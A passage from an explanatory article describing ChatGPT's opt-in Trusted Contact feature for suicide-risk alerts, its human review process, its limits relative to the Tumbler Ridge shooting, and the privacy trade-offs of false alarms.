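OpenAI handles the risk of suicide differently. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Since May 2026, adults have been able to name one person, such as a friend or relative, whom ChatGPT may alert instead. That person has to accept the invitation within a week.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), if software detects a possible serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their trusted contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews every case before an alert goes out, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message that suicide or self-harm came up in a worrying way, with no quotations or transcripts.

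According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a user who gets no warning can assume that the conversation won't go to human review for this purpose. OpenAI also concedes that an alert may not reflect what the user is feeling. An hour is quick for human review but could be too long for someone in immediate danger, so ChatGPT continues to suggest crisis lines and emergency services.

This feature would not have produced a warning before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It began three months after the shooting, covers suicide but not violence towards others, and works only for adults who opt in. The user had told ChatGPT that she was a minor. A separate system for teenagers, introduced in autumn 2025, may alert parents who have linked their account to their child's if software and human reviewers find signs of acute distress.

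False alarms are easier to accept when the user has consented and the response is gentler. The user has picked the contact in advance, knows that an alert may be coming and can remove the contact at any time. A mistaken alert still reveals something very private, but a worried friend is usually a much smaller problem than a police investigation. If the phone company offered the same option, the customer who was only moving to Lisbon might get a puzzled call from a sister. A suicidal customer would hear from someone who knew them far better than the support agent did.
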